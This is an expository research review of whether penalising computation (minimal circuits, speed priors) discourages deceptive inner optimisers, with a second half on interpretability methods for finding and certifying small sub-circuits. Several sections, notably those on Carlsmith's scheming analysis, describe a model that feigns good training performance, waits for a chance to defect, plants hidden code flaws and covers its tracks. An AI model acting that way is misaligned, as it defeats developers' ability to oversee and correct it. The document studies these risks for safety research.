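Hubinger remarks that the circuit is, in a sense, trying to do the right thing. L looks for a policy that solves the task and runs the first one it finds. Hubinger and colleagues had been concerned mainly with learned objectives that differ from the developers' own. Here the outer circuit's criterion, fitting the examples, can be entirely acceptable, and the danger comes from how the circuit searches. The circuit as a whole is selected for being small, but that doesn't make it search for small policies.

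The result therefore gives no reason to expect deception from a minimal circuit that acts directly, and Hubinger thought a penalty on computation might still be part of a solution. The penalty can't be the whole solution if models learn while they run, because that learning "won't inherit any safety guarantees".

Christiano, who largely accepted this answer to his *Open question*, later asked whether the search for minimal circuits ever produces deception by itself, or whether something else always causes it. In the three-task example, the cause is the list that puts short rules first. If minimisation never causes deception by itself, developers could keep using it and try to make any search that a model learns use minimisation too.

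He sketched how this might work in cases where a single bad answer does little harm. Suppose developers have a "safe search", which penalises computation heavily and never finds deceptive models, and use it to find a model M. M runs its own ordinary, unsafe search, finds a predictor X and reports X's forecast. The forecast concerns the distant future, so a human judge cannot check it and must rely on how M arrived at it. M could have used safe search to find a different predictor, Y. A judge who understands the case for safe search will trust Y over X when they disagree, so training on the judge's verdicts pushes M towards searching safely.

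This requires a safe search that performs as well as an unsafe one, and a judge who knows how M searched. L has no such judge, because its score depends only on its labels. Christiano thought it was "totally unclear" whether the approach could work at every level of search, but he found it plausible enough that Hubinger's counterexample should not discourage people from penalising computation.

### Attempts to pass the pressure on

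Researchers call this the problem of forwarding the speed prior. A speed prior is a preference for faster programs, and researchers want a preference for which the best-scoring search applies the same preference to the programs it searches through. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* treats this as the central problem with using speed against deception, and reviews several unsuccessful attempts to solve it by James Lucassen, who worked on it under Hubinger's mentorship.

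Lucassen began with a simple search called dovetailing. In each round, a dovetailer adds the next shortest program and runs every program added so far for one step. It stops when a program finishes with a good enough result. There are about 1,000 programs shorter than 10 bits, so a 10-bit program joins at about round 1,000. If it needs 5,000 steps, it finishes at about round 6,000. A 12-bit program that needs 100 steps joins at about round 4,000 and finishes at about round 4,100, so the dovetailer finds it first. A 14-bit program that needs 100 steps joins only at about round 16,000, after the slow 10-bit program has finished. Dovetailing thus favours a mixture of shortness and speed, and a designer can change the mixture by changing how many programs it adds in each round and how many steps it runs each one.

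Lucassen hoped to find a mixture that would select a dovetailer with the same mixture inside it. But the number of bits needed to write down a mixture varied too erratically. By his count, a ratio of 1 to 2 takes about one bit, while the nearly identical ratio of 50 to 101 takes about 12. The running time also depends on where the good programs are in the list. He did not settle whether a stable mixture exists.

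He then tried restricting the circuits to trees, in which each gate's output goes to only one place. He thought that a tree cannot share gates between tasks, so it must contain a separate part for each task, and the whole can be minimal only if every part is. He had no formal proof, and a small example counts against the idea. Suppose one task is to test whether exactly one of two bits is 1, which takes four gates. The other is the same test on bits that are never both 1, which takes a single OR gate. The four gates solve both tasks, so the smallest tree for the pair uses four gates on the second task when one would do.

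Trees are also wasteful, because they have to recompute any result they use twice. The 28-gate circuit that tests whether eight bits contain an odd number of 1s uses the output of each early block twice. As a tree, the knockout version of the same design takes 84 gates. For 1,024 bits, it takes about 1.4 million gates as a tree and 4,092 with sharing. Lucassen also suspected that a preference for small trees would prevent models from generalising to new inputs.

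Another approach starts from the cost of a search, which is roughly

number of candidates × (steps to generate + steps to run + steps to score) + steps in the final run.

If each of 1,000 candidates takes 10 steps to generate, 100 to run and 5 to score, and the chosen program then runs for 100 steps, the total is 115,100 steps. The final run is less than 0.1% of this, so a penalty on the total hardly distinguishes a chosen program that takes 100 steps from one that takes 200. Lucassen considered giving the model a tool that runs and scores candidates with a smaller penalty per step. Even if the tool's steps carried no penalty, generating the candidates would take 10,000 steps and the final run would still be only about 1% of the penalised total. The penalty would then favour programs that are quick to generate, which is much like favouring simple ones. A model might also disguise other computations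 as candidates to reduce its penalty.

In his last proposal, the model can either answer directly or output a learning algorithm to run in its place, and the developers penalise only the program that gives the answer. It is hard to decide what to show the learning algorithm. If it receives the original question, the model can work out the answer, however long that takes, and output a program that just prints it, which runs almost instantly. If it receives nothing informative, the model has no basis for choosing an algorithm suited to the question.

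The review also covers Paul Colognese's work on which measure of speed to penalise. A limit on the maximum number of steps leaves room for misbehaviour on every input that needs fewer, just as the 50 steps for coins leave room for the 45-step rule on payments. Colognese therefore prefers to penalise the average number of steps. In the example, the penalty would then count 35 more steps for running the deceptive rule than for running the honest one. But L would have to keep searching after finding a rule that fits, which also takes steps. The distinction makes no difference for a Boolean circuit, because every gate runs on every input.

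A more basic obstacle may be that finding the smallest circuit for a given function is a well-known hard problem. The review cites a 2020 result by Santhanam that if a certain unproven conjecture about pseudorandomness holds and an efficient algorithm solves the minimal-circuit problem, then private-key encryption is impossible. A training method that ran in a reasonable time, forwarded its speed bias perfectly and always arrived at the minimal circuit would solve that problem, so a proof that it works could, given the conjecture, also rule out private-key encryption. The review suggests some ways around this. The hard cases might be exotic functions that never come up in realistic tasks, or the method might only get close to the minimal circuit, which would be enough only if the smallest deceptive model were larger than the circuits the method finds.

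## When a small circuit will contain search

Hubinger's argument that a minimal circuit can be deceptive assumes that, for some tasks, the smallest circuit searches for a policy before it acts. A circuit that doesn't search can store the answers or compute them directly, without comparing candidates. The task determines which of these three methods takes the fewest gates.

### Stored answers and search

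For a task with n bits of input and a one-bit answer, a complete table of answers has 2^n entries, but a circuit can reproduce any such table with about 2^n/n gates. That is roughly 100 gates for n = 10 and 36 million for n = 30. In *Reviewing Bounds on the Circuit Size of the Hardest Functions*, Frandsen and Miltersen (2005) analyse Lupanov's construction, which gives this figure. The construction arranges the table as a grid and cuts the grid into strips a few rows high. Within a strip, a column can follow only a limited number of patterns, so the circuit computes each pattern once and reuses it. Their more exact bound is about twice 2^n/n at n = 10 and one and a half times at n = 30.

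Some functions need nearly this many gates. A circuit with 30 inputs and tens of millions of gates can be described in at most about 32 bits per gate, by Frandsen and Miltersen's method of counting. A table for 30 bits of input has about 1.07 billion entries, and every combination of entries is a different function. There are fewer circuits with up to 33 million gates than there are functions, so some of these functions need more than 33 million gates.

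Suppose a search circuit considers 1,000 candidates and uses 500 gates to generate and test each one. A circuit cannot loop, so it needs separate gates for each candidate, or 500,000 in total. For 10 bits of input, that is about 5,000 times as many gates as storing the answers would take. The search starts to need fewer gates than storage at 24 bits, and at 30 bits storage takes about 70 times as many gates as the search.

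The search needs few gates only because it considers few candidates. If it had to try all 2^30 strings of 30 bits, at 500 gates each, it would need about 540 billion gates, or 15,000 times as many as storing the answers does.

The comparison is also limited to functions that a small search can compute. Claude Shannon showed in 1949 that almost all functions need exponentially large circuits, so no search with 500,000 gates can compute a typical function of 30 bits. A task that suits search has some structure, such as a test that takes few gates and recognises a right answer. The same structure may allow a direct method that is even smaller than the search. *A 4n Lower Bound on the Combinational Complexity of Certain Symmetric Boolean Functions* (Zwick, 1991) shows that about 5n gates, or about 150 for 30 bits, can test whether the number of 1s in an n-bit input is divisible by four.

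Search therefore gives the smallest circuit when there are too many inputs to store answers for, a short list of candidates reliably contains a good one, testing a candidate takes few gates, and no direct method takes fewer gates than search. The last condition is the hardest to establish because it requires a proof that no smaller circuit exists, and even for Zwick's simple function the lower bound in the paper is only about 4n gates.

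Hubinger and colleagues make a related comparison in terms of the effort that training has to put in. Suppose a model faces N situations that each need a different policy. Training can supply P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. Building a search that contributes x bits in every situation uses up f(x) of the training bits, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then receives

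(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Let P be 10,000 bits, and suppose that building a search worth 20 bits, enough to pick one option out of about a million, uses 2,000 of them. With ten situations, each receives 1,000 bits without search and 820 with it. With 1,000 situations, each receives 10 bits without search and 28 with it. Diverse tasks therefore favour search in this model. But this rests on the assumption that no policy works in two situations, which excludes a direct method that covers them all.

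### Speed priors

Counting gates penalises computation severely, and the speed prior penalises it much less. In the speed prior's usual form, a program that is l bits long and runs for t steps has a probability proportional to 2^(−l)/t, so doubling the running time lowers the probability as much as adding one bit to the program. A program of 1,000 bits that takes 1,000 steps is about as probable as one of 990 bits that takes a million steps.

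Schmidhuber (2002) proposed the original speed prior because pure simplicity measures give high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute. Under his prior, data that need more than about n units of computation have a combined probability of 1/n. Filan, Leike and Hutter (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved that a variant can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute either version, so a speed prior is an idealisation that developers could not train with directly.

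Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argued that a speed prior gives no advantage to inner optimisers. He assumed that an intelligent program must either search by brute force or contain knowledge that shortens the search, and that each bit of knowledge halves the search at best. Suppose the solution to a problem is 20 bits long. Brute force tries about a million candidates, which adds 20 bits to the penalty for running time. Storing the solution adds 20 bits to the penalty for length. A search with 12 bits of built-in knowledge has 256 candidates left to try, so it adds 12 bits for length and 8 for running time. All three have the same total penalty, before counting the code for the search. On this assumption, an inner optimiser is no more probable than a program that already contains what the optimiser would have found.

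The tie occurs only because there is one solution to find. If a program has to solve 100 unrelated problems with 20-bit solutions, storing the solutions takes 2,000 bits. Searching for all of them takes 100 times as long as searching for one, which raises the time penalty from 20 bits to only about 27. Search then has a much lower total penalty unless its code is very long. Demski's conclusion would still hold if a single short rule could solve all 100 problems, since a program could store the rule.

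Demski called his assumption "very fake", and a commenter gave a counterexample from linear equations. Suppose there are 10,000 unknowns, each either 0 or 1. Trying every combination carries a time penalty of about 10,000 bits, and storing the solution takes 10,000 bits. Gaussian elimination, which removes one unknown at a time, needs roughly 10,000³ steps, a time penalty of 40 bits. Its program is short, and the length doesn't depend on the number of unknowns. If the program is 1,000 bits long, the total for elimination is 1,040 bits, far less than for either alternative.

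The commenter found the assumption more plausible for NP-hard problems, which have no known fast general solution. But if intelligence were like that, every intelligent agent would need an enormous description, and there would be no better way to build one than brute force. The commenter thought it more likely that brute-force search is a poor model of intelligence.

The Gaussian elimination example undermines Demski's argument, but it doesn't show that a speed prior favours inner optimisers, because Gaussian elimination never ranks options. Demski thought the worst case would be a world where some kinds of intelligence don't look like search and nobody has fully catalogued them. In that world, an inner optimiser could be cleverer than the training process that found it, and training would favour it for that reason.

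### The cost of deceptive reasoning

Penalising computation might discourage deceptive behaviour even where it doesn't discourage search. A deceptive model, like Christiano's downstream daemon, has to work out from its own objective that it should do the task, which takes extra computation. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger (2022) describes deceptive planning as one step removed from planning for the intended goal.

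Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) divides the extra reasoning into three parts. The model has to decide to perform well in training and check whether the time has come to act on its own objective. It may also try to undermine its developers before then, for instance by putting hidden flaws into code, and it would have to cover its tracks. Carlsmith thinks the decision could be easy and that the check would be harder if developers monitor the model closely and set traps for it.

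To estimate how much computation the decision alone takes, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision takes ten steps, and the model does no work on the task until it has decided, deception uses about 0.1% of the available computation.

Deception may also have an advantage in simplicity because, as Hubinger argued, many simple goals would lead a model to perform well in training. To estimate the maximum size of this advantage, Carlsmith supposes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most a million parameters, so a goal that leaves out honesty saves at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters.

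The true saving is probably far smaller, because a deceptive model already needs the concept of honesty to know what its developers want. Its goal needs only a pointer to a concept it already has. Fifty bits can label 2^50 different concepts, so at one parameter per bit, a simpler pointer saves at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

Carlsmith concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal. His figures for the two differ by a factor of a thousand, but one is a share of computation and the other a share of parameters, and nobody has established how to weigh one against the other. The result also depends on what "simple" means. Hubinger measures the length of a model's algorithm when rewritten as ordinary code, while Carlsmith prefers to count the parameters the network uses for it. By Carlsmith's measure, if the extra reasoning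 needs parameters of its own, it could make a deceptive model more complex as well as slower.

The extra computation could also be much less than 0.1%. The model might do the extra reasoning in parallel with its work on the task, or store the conclusion "perform well in training" and look it up when needed. Hubinger considers such storage a major weakness in the argument from speed. However, the stored conclusion takes up space, much as a goal does. Carlsmith adds that once a stored conclusion produces good behaviour by itself, training might keep it and discard the goal that led to it. The check for an opportunity to defect is harder to store because its result can change with each input.

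Developers could try to raise the cost. Colognese (2022), in *Deception?! I ain’t got time for that!*, suggests two ways to penalise average computation.

- In *pondering*, a small network reads its own output and runs again, and training penalises the average number of runs. Models that write out their reasoning already vary their computation in a similar way.
- In *early exiting*, developers attach an output to many of the network's layers and reward it for answering from an early one.

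Tests for deception during training would help too, since a deceptive model would have to use computation to pass them. But a model that was already deceptive could sabotage its early layers to get more time, and memory that lasts between training episodes would let it store its plans.

A strong speed penalty also affects what the model learns about its task. Hubinger imagines training a model to predict spheres bouncing in a box, where each sphere meets only its near neighbours during training. A simplicity bias favours one rule for collisions between any two spheres, while a speed bias favours checking only the near neighbours, which fails once the spheres mix. More varied training data would reduce this problem, though Hubinger notes that a strong enough speed bias produces a table of memorised answers.

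He also cites double descent, a pattern in which larger networks first do better on new data, then worse, then better again. Performance dips lowest at about the size where a network can only just fit its training data, which is where a search for the smallest adequate network would stop. This counts against penalising size but not necessarily depth. In scaling experiments, networks with very different ratios of depth to width performed about equally well, and a commenter on Hubinger's post pointed out that double-descent experiments vary the width, which hardly affects the number of sequential steps.

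### What gradient descent selects for

A minimal circuit has no spare gates, but a network can have spare capacity because developers fix its size before they train it. An ordinary network performs the same number of operations on every input, whether or not they contribute to the answer, and leaving capacity unused does not improve its score. A check for whether training has ended therefore lowers the score only if it uses weights that could otherwise have improved it.

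Carlsmith's 0.1% is a loss of this second kind, and it matters only if training is thorough enough to recover losses that small. He thinks the speed and simplicity effects could both easily be outweighed by larger influences, such as when developers stop training or how much reasoning they let the model write out.

Fixed size also weakens the usual reason for expecting inner search, which is that a search procedure is a compact way to specify a complicated policy. Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, replies that search shortens the description but requires more computation. Human programmers value short programs because their time is scarce, while gradient descent selects for the best performance from a fixed amount of computation. Any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for a better direct policy.

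Vendrov's illustrative network performs at most 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Fifty steps are too few to test 1,000 candidates one after another. If the network tests them all at once, each candidate gets 100 bytes of memory and a thousandth of the arithmetic. A collection of learned rules could use all the memory and arithmetic to produce one answer.

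Vendrov accepts that some tasks are exceptions. In randomised mazes there may be few regularities for rules to exploit, so search wastes little computation and a simplicity bias could be enough to favour it. Evolution may also have favoured search in humans for a reason that doesn't apply to networks. A genome is too small to specify every connection in a brain, so evolution had to find compact instructions, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly.

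John Wentworth objected that Vendrov's definition of search was too narrow. For Wentworth, a general search process takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it, and listing whole plans and scoring them is only the crudest way to do this. Someone planning a trip to the shops finds a free hour in the calendar, picks a shop near where they will be, and leaves the details for later, rather than imagining thousands of trips. Ignoring most of the constraints at first gives a simpler problem, and its solution guides the search for a full plan. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives a straight line to the exit, which helps in choosing which passages to try first.

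Wentworth gives two reasons why training would favour this kind of search. First, its shortcuts depend mostly on the environment and little on the goal, so a model can learn them once and use them for many goals. Second, search breaks a problem into smaller ones, and reusing one search procedure for all of them takes fewer weights than learning a separate procedure for each. For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and a procedure that accepts any start and destination can find both.

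Much of this disagreement is about how to define search. Vendrov counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates, so a human who considers a few dozen possibilities is not doing much searching, and Gaussian elimination is not searching at all. His argument is strong against the idea that a network tests thousands of complete answers in one pass, but much weaker against the idea that it solves a few subproblems with learned shortcuts, because that takes little computation. Such a procedure still counts as an inner optimiser if it compares options by an objective it represents.

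The other disagreement is over whether gradient descent favours compact algorithms at all. Wentworth argues that an algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves the others free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. Vendrov answered a similar argument using the example of a network that is just a square grid of numbers. Almost every random grid computes a function with no description shorter than the grid itself, so the bias towards shorter descriptions is negligible. He thinks training favours functions that are numerically small, which isn't the same as having a short description.

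*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) has since weakened this reply by linking small weights to short programs. But the link is about the smallest weights that can perform the task, and gradient descent may not find them. Some short programs, such as Gaussian elimination, also compute the answer directly, without search, so a bias towards short programs favours search only on tasks where the search program is shorter.

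Recent work on what training favours has focused on behaviour. The "behavioral selection model", which Redwood Research published in December 2025, starts from the principle that training strengthens whatever internal patterns produce rewarded behaviour. An AI can behave in a highly rewarded way because it wants reward for its own sake, because it has a long-term goal that reward serves, or because it has a patchwork of motives for different situations. Whether a network searches therefore depends on the biases of training and the capacity of the network, as well as on reward. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them.

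The model is a way of reasoning about training, not an experiment, so direct evidence has to come from inside networks. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* reports a trained agent whose internal planning strongly resembles a search from both ends of a problem. Gradient descent can therefore produce search without anyone programming it in, which is consistent with Vendrov's exception for mazes.

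### Searching and controlling

A model can pursue a goal without searching. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that the word "optimiser" covers two kinds of process. Selection examines many options and picks one, while control acts in the world and keeps adjusting. *Control vs Selection* gives the example of a heat-seeking missile, which keeps turning towards more heat until it reaches its target. A device would be doing selection if it could teleport its user anywhere and back to look for the target before committing to a place.

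Demski later applied this to learned models and called the two kinds mesa-search and mesa-control. A mesa-searcher generates options and evaluates them. A mesa-controller uses learned rules to move towards a goal, as a thermostat switches on the heating when a room is too cold. Only the mesa-searcher is an inner optimiser by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Vendrov's argument likewise applies only to search, and he thinks gradient descent might well produce control, including control with several levels and internal representations of outcomes.

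Controllers may be less dangerous, since a simple one does not plan against its developers. Vendrov guesses that a search system is more likely than an equally capable controller to fail catastrophically in new situations. But *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* describes agents that learn how to learn, which made Demski doubt that all controllers are as harmless as a thermostat. An agent trained by reward on many similar problems can keep improving at a new one after its developers have frozen its weights. For example, it may try several slot machines and then stay with the one that pays best. An agent that adapts like this could behave in novel and clever ways without listing options and scoring them.

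One commenter thought this was almost no evidence of search, because any good policy for slot machines has to depend on which ones have paid out, just as a policy for a video game has to depend on where the ball is. Demski agreed that a good model of the data can resemble a learner, using weather as an example. If rain always lasts exactly two days, a model needs only a fixed rule to predict it. If longer wet spells make further rain more likely, the model's forecasts of rain improve as it sees more rain. If the pattern itself keeps changing, the model has to infer the current pattern from recent days, and at some point a general procedure for this becomes easier to learn than a separate rule for every pattern.

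This progression has no clear point where rules turn into learning, and even the final model does not have to compare options by an objective. A mesa-controller can have an objective that its developers do not want, but it contains no search process for them to find and remove.

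## How to define and test a compact sub-circuit

Some trained networks may well search, but the claim that the search happens in "a small part of the model" is too vague to test. Researchers make it precise by running a sub-circuit without the rest of the network and comparing its output with the whole network's. The claim becomes that k of the network's n components reproduce the network's output, within a stated tolerance, on a stated set of inputs. How closely the outputs match is called the sub-circuit's faithfulness.

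Anyone who makes this claim has to choose which units to count, which inputs to cover, what to replace the missing components with, and how much error to allow, and each choice can change k.

### Choices that change the measured size

The units of a sub-circuit can be weights, neurons, attention heads or learned features. A neuron computes one number from the previous layer. An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. A learned feature is a pattern across many neurons that researchers train a second network to pick out.

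Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, study several small vision networks, including one with 31 neurons and 10,479 weights that recognises handwritten digits. A neuron in its first layer takes in all 784 pixels and has 785 weights, while a neuron in its second layer has 14. Each is about 3% of the network's neurons, but the first-layer neuron has 7.5% of the weights and the second-layer neuron has 0.1%.

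Describing a sub-circuit in large units can make it look smaller than it is. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues describe sub-circuits as sets of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers, which contain a transformer's neurons. One MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has 3,072 neurons, so a sub-circuit that includes three of these layers includes more than 9,000 neurons.

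A sub-circuit's size also depends on the range of inputs on which it must match the network. Hadad and colleagues look for a separate sub-circuit for each group of three images of the same digit. If it must also match the network on every image that differs from one of the three by at most 0.005 at each pixel, it needs 14.5 neurons on average. Raising the limit to 0.05 raises the average to 28.8, which is nearly the whole network. A sub-circuit found on ordinary inputs can leave out any machinery that affects the output only on unusual ones, and in a deceptive model that may be the machinery researchers most need to find.

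Researchers also have to replace the outputs of the missing components, a step called ablation. The simplest replacement is zero, but if a component never outputs zero in normal use, this may push the rest of the network into unfamiliar behaviour. Another replacement is the component's average output.

A third option is to take the values from a related input. Shi and colleagues give the example of a language model that must complete "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. Researchers run the model on the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, and use the values from that run for everything outside the sub-circuit. The two sentences have the same grammar and subject, so the substituted values still carry that information, and the sub-circuit only has to contain the parts that respond to the year.

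Testing a model's components by copying their activations from one run to another could miss an optimiser's objective. Suppose a model plans a route to the exit in two different mazes. Its representation of "reach the exit" is the same in both, so copying it from one run to the other changes nothing. Researchers would leave it out of the sub-circuit even though the search depends on it.

In the digit network, sub-circuits that match the full network's score to within 0.5 have an average of 20.0 neurons when zeros replace the removed neurons, and 19.2 when averages do. If the replacements can be any values that arise from images within 0.005 of the original at each pixel, the average falls to 11.3, because the removed neurons still behave almost as usual. When the limit is 0.05, the average is 23.2. In one run of another experiment, Hadad and colleagues' procedure removed every neuron and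 still met the standard, because the replacements came from images almost identical to the one being tested and could supply the answer without any sub-circuit.

A looser tolerance also allows a smaller circuit. The digit network gives each possible digit a score. For images within 0.01 of the originals, keeping the correct digit's score within 0.5 takes 22.0 neurons on average, while keeping it within 3 takes 12.3. The circuit's size also depends on how error is measured. Keeping all ten scores within 4 takes 28.1 neurons, while preserving half of the winning digit's lead over the runner-up takes 12.0.

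Shi and colleagues define faithfulness as an average over a dataset, which can hide rare failures. A sub-circuit that matches the model exactly on 9,999 inputs but differs by 10 on one other has an average error of only 0.001. A worst-case standard would reject it at any tolerance below 10.

### Four standards of minimality

A faithful sub-circuit may still contain components it doesn't need. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that takes two bits, x1 and x2, and has six components:

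- v1 = x2
- v2 = v3 = x1
- v4 = v5 = x1 ⊕ x2
- v6 = x2 ⊕ x2 = 0

The symbol ⊕ means XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. The network combines all six components with XOR. Two equal terms cancel, so v2 cancels v3, v4 cancels v5, and the output is x2. A sub-circuit combines only the components it keeps, and it is faithful if it outputs x2 for every input.

The paper distinguishes four standards of minimality, from weakest to strongest.

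1. A sub-circuit is *quasi-minimal* if removing at least one of its components would break it. The example is {v1, v2, v3, v4, v5}. Without v1, the other four cancel and the output is always 0.
2. It is *locally minimal* if removing any single component would break it. The example is {v1, v2, v3}. Removing v1 leaves 0, and removing v2 or v3 leaves x1 ⊕ x2.
3. It is *subset-minimal* if no smaller selection of its own components is faithful. {v1, v2, v3} fails this test because v1 is enough by itself. {v2, v4} passes, since x1 ⊕ (x1 ⊕ x2) = x2 and neither component outputs x2 alone.
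4. It is *cardinally minimal* if no faithful sub-circuit anywhere in the network has fewer components. Only {v1} passes.

The same network therefore has "minimal" sub-circuits of five, three, two and one components. The five-component example is also locally minimal, because removing any one of v1 to v5 changes the output. The full set of six is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because removing v6 has no effect.

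The usual way to find a small sub-circuit is to start with the whole network and try removing one component at a time, keeping each removal that leaves the sub-circuit faithful. In this example, only v6 can be removed first, and no other component can then be removed on its own. The procedure therefore always stops at five components, although one would be enough. Trying the remaining components again does not help, because the unnecessary ones can only be removed in pairs.

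### Guarantees that cover a whole range

Hadad and colleagues set two standards that apply to continuous ranges instead of a list of samples. For *input robustness*, the missing components have fixed values, such as zero, and the input varies. If G is the full network and C the sub-circuit, then

|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z within ε of a sampled input,

where δ is the tolerance. For *patching robustness*, the sub-circuit's input stays fixed and the values of the missing components vary. The error must stay within δ for every set of values that some input in the chosen range could produce in the full network.

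To certify input robustness, they combine the network and the sub-circuit into one doubled network.

1. They place a copy of the network beside the original and give both the same input.
2. In the copy, they fix every component outside the sub-circuit at its substitute value.
3. A program called a verifier calculates limits on the difference between the two outputs across the whole range.
4. If the difference cannot exceed δ, the sub-circuit passes. If the limits are too loose to decide, the verifier divides the problem into smaller cases until it has an answer or runs out of time.

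For example, suppose the full network outputs 2a + 0.1b, and the sub-circuit keeps a but sets b to zero, so the error is 0.1b. If the verifier proves that b stays between 0 and 4 throughout the input range, the error is at most 0.4 and the sub-circuit passes at a tolerance of 0.5. A test on samples where b stayed below 1 would find errors below 0.1, but it could not rule out a larger error on another input.

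For patching robustness, the two copies have separate inputs. The first copy is the full network, which runs on an image that can vary. The second copy runs on the original image, but the verifier replaces its values outside the sub-circuit with those from the first copy. Three connected copies can certify both kinds of robustness together.

The experiments compare certified sub-circuits with ones that match the network only on sampled images. The table gives the results for input robustness. The components are neurons in the digit network and image filters in the others.

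| Task | Components in network | Average size, samples only | Share of these that hold across the range | Average size, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| Small photographs | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

Most sub-circuits that passed on sampled inputs failed on some nearby input. In the digit network, changes of at most 0.01 per pixel made about four in five fail. When Hadad and colleagues raised the limit to 0.05, all of them failed.

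Sampling still mostly identified the right neurons. At a limit of 0.01, a certified sub-circuit had about four neurons that were missing from the sampled one, which had fewer than one that was missing from the certified one. A certified sub-circuit can also be smaller than a sampled one. For one traffic sign, a certified sub-circuit of 26 filters held across the range, while a sampled one of 35 did not.

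Tests of patching robustness gave a similar result. Of the digit sub-circuits chosen with zeros as substitutes, 58% held when the substitutes could vary, as did 56% of those chosen with averages. For photographs, the shares were 46% and 33%, excluding the 31% of cases in which the verifier ran out of time. At a tolerance of 0.1, the certified photograph sub-circuits in this experiment kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they were not compact.

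Certifying a range of substitutes can also make it easier to find small sub-circuits. If adding components never breaks a faithful sub-circuit, removing one component at a time always reaches a subset-minimal one. The toy network lacks this property, because v1 is faithful alone but v1 and v2 together are not. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds if a sub-circuit meets both robustness standards and the range for the substitutes includes the range for the inputs. They also have to assume that any mixture of component values from different inputs could come from a single input. This is a strong assumption, and two neurons that vary but always agree would violate it.

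With this property, researchers can also find a lower limit on the size of any faithful sub-circuit. They look for groups of components whose removal breaks the full network's behaviour. Every faithful sub-circuit must contain at least one member of each group. For example, if the groups are {a}, {b, c} and {c, d}, the sub-circuit needs at least two components, and a and c might be enough. Hadad and colleagues checked groups of up to three neurons in the digit network, which took thousands of checks per image. Some of the sub-circuits they had found by removing one neuron at a time were as small as this limit allowed, so they were cardinally minimal.

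These certificates cover very little of a network's behaviour. Each applies to images almost identical to the sampled ones and does not cover a new photograph of the same object. The networks have at most 72 components, yet certifying one sub-circuit for input robustness took between 3 and 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for testing on samples. Transformers are still difficult to verify.

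### Tests on language models

Evidence about language models therefore comes from samples. In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested six published sub-circuits against three ideal standards:

- *Equivalence*: the sub-circuit and the full model outscore each other about equally often.
- *Independence*: once researchers ablate the sub-circuit, the remaining network's scores on the task are statistically unrelated to the full model's.
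- *Minimality*: no connection in the sub-circuit matters as little as connections that researchers add at random.

Researchers had written two of the six sub-circuits into a model by hand, and these passed all three tests. The other four came from trained transformers. The one that continues a pattern from earlier in the text passed the tests of independence and minimality. The one that completes code documentation passed only minimality. The remaining two, one that selects a later year and one that identifies who receives something, passed none.

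A pass means only that the researchers found no significant evidence that the sub-circuit falls short of the standard, and a fail doesn't mean that it is useless. The four sub-circuits were far better than random selections of connections. Two of them were larger than necessary, since removing 20% of their connections had little effect on how well they matched the model.

The test of independence matters most for removing an inner optimiser. A faithful sub-circuit can produce the behaviour when researchers replace everything else, but a developer who wants to disable a search needs to know what the network does without it. In the toy network, {v2, v4} is faithful, yet ablating v2 and v3 together leaves the network's output unchanged. Ablating v1 makes the output always 0, even though {v2, v4} remains and could compute x2 by itself.

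### More than one faithful sub-circuit

The toy network has 64 possible selections of components, and 16 of them compute x2. Five of these are subset-minimal: v1 alone, and four pairs that combine v2 or v3 with v4 or v5. v1 passes x2 on, while each pair mixes x2 with x1 and then removes x1.

Trained networks have the same ambiguity. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, then ran every possible sub-circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They also looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these sub-circuits as a logic gate that fitted its activity, and found an average of about 536 per sub-circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

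They then worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that might carry its intermediate results. To test a match, they copied the neurons' values from one run into another and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried two ways of computing XOR. One combines "a OR b" with "NOT (a AND b)", and the other combines "a AND NOT b" with "b AND NOT a". They found a total of 159 perfect matches in the same network, including some for each algorithm.

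Many of the 85 sub-circuits must overlap, and some contain unnecessary parts, so the network does not have 85 separate mechanisms. Preferring the smallest sub-circuits would shorten the list. But Méloux and colleagues doubt that having one extra component is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments neither simplicity nor sparsity narrowed the explanations to one.

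As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of interpreted sub-circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-circuits.

Training networks to compute more logic gates at once reduced the number of valid explanations for each gate, although there was no clear further reduction beyond four gates. Large language models learn far more than four tasks, so they might have fewer valid explanations for each task than these small networks, but nobody has shown that they do.

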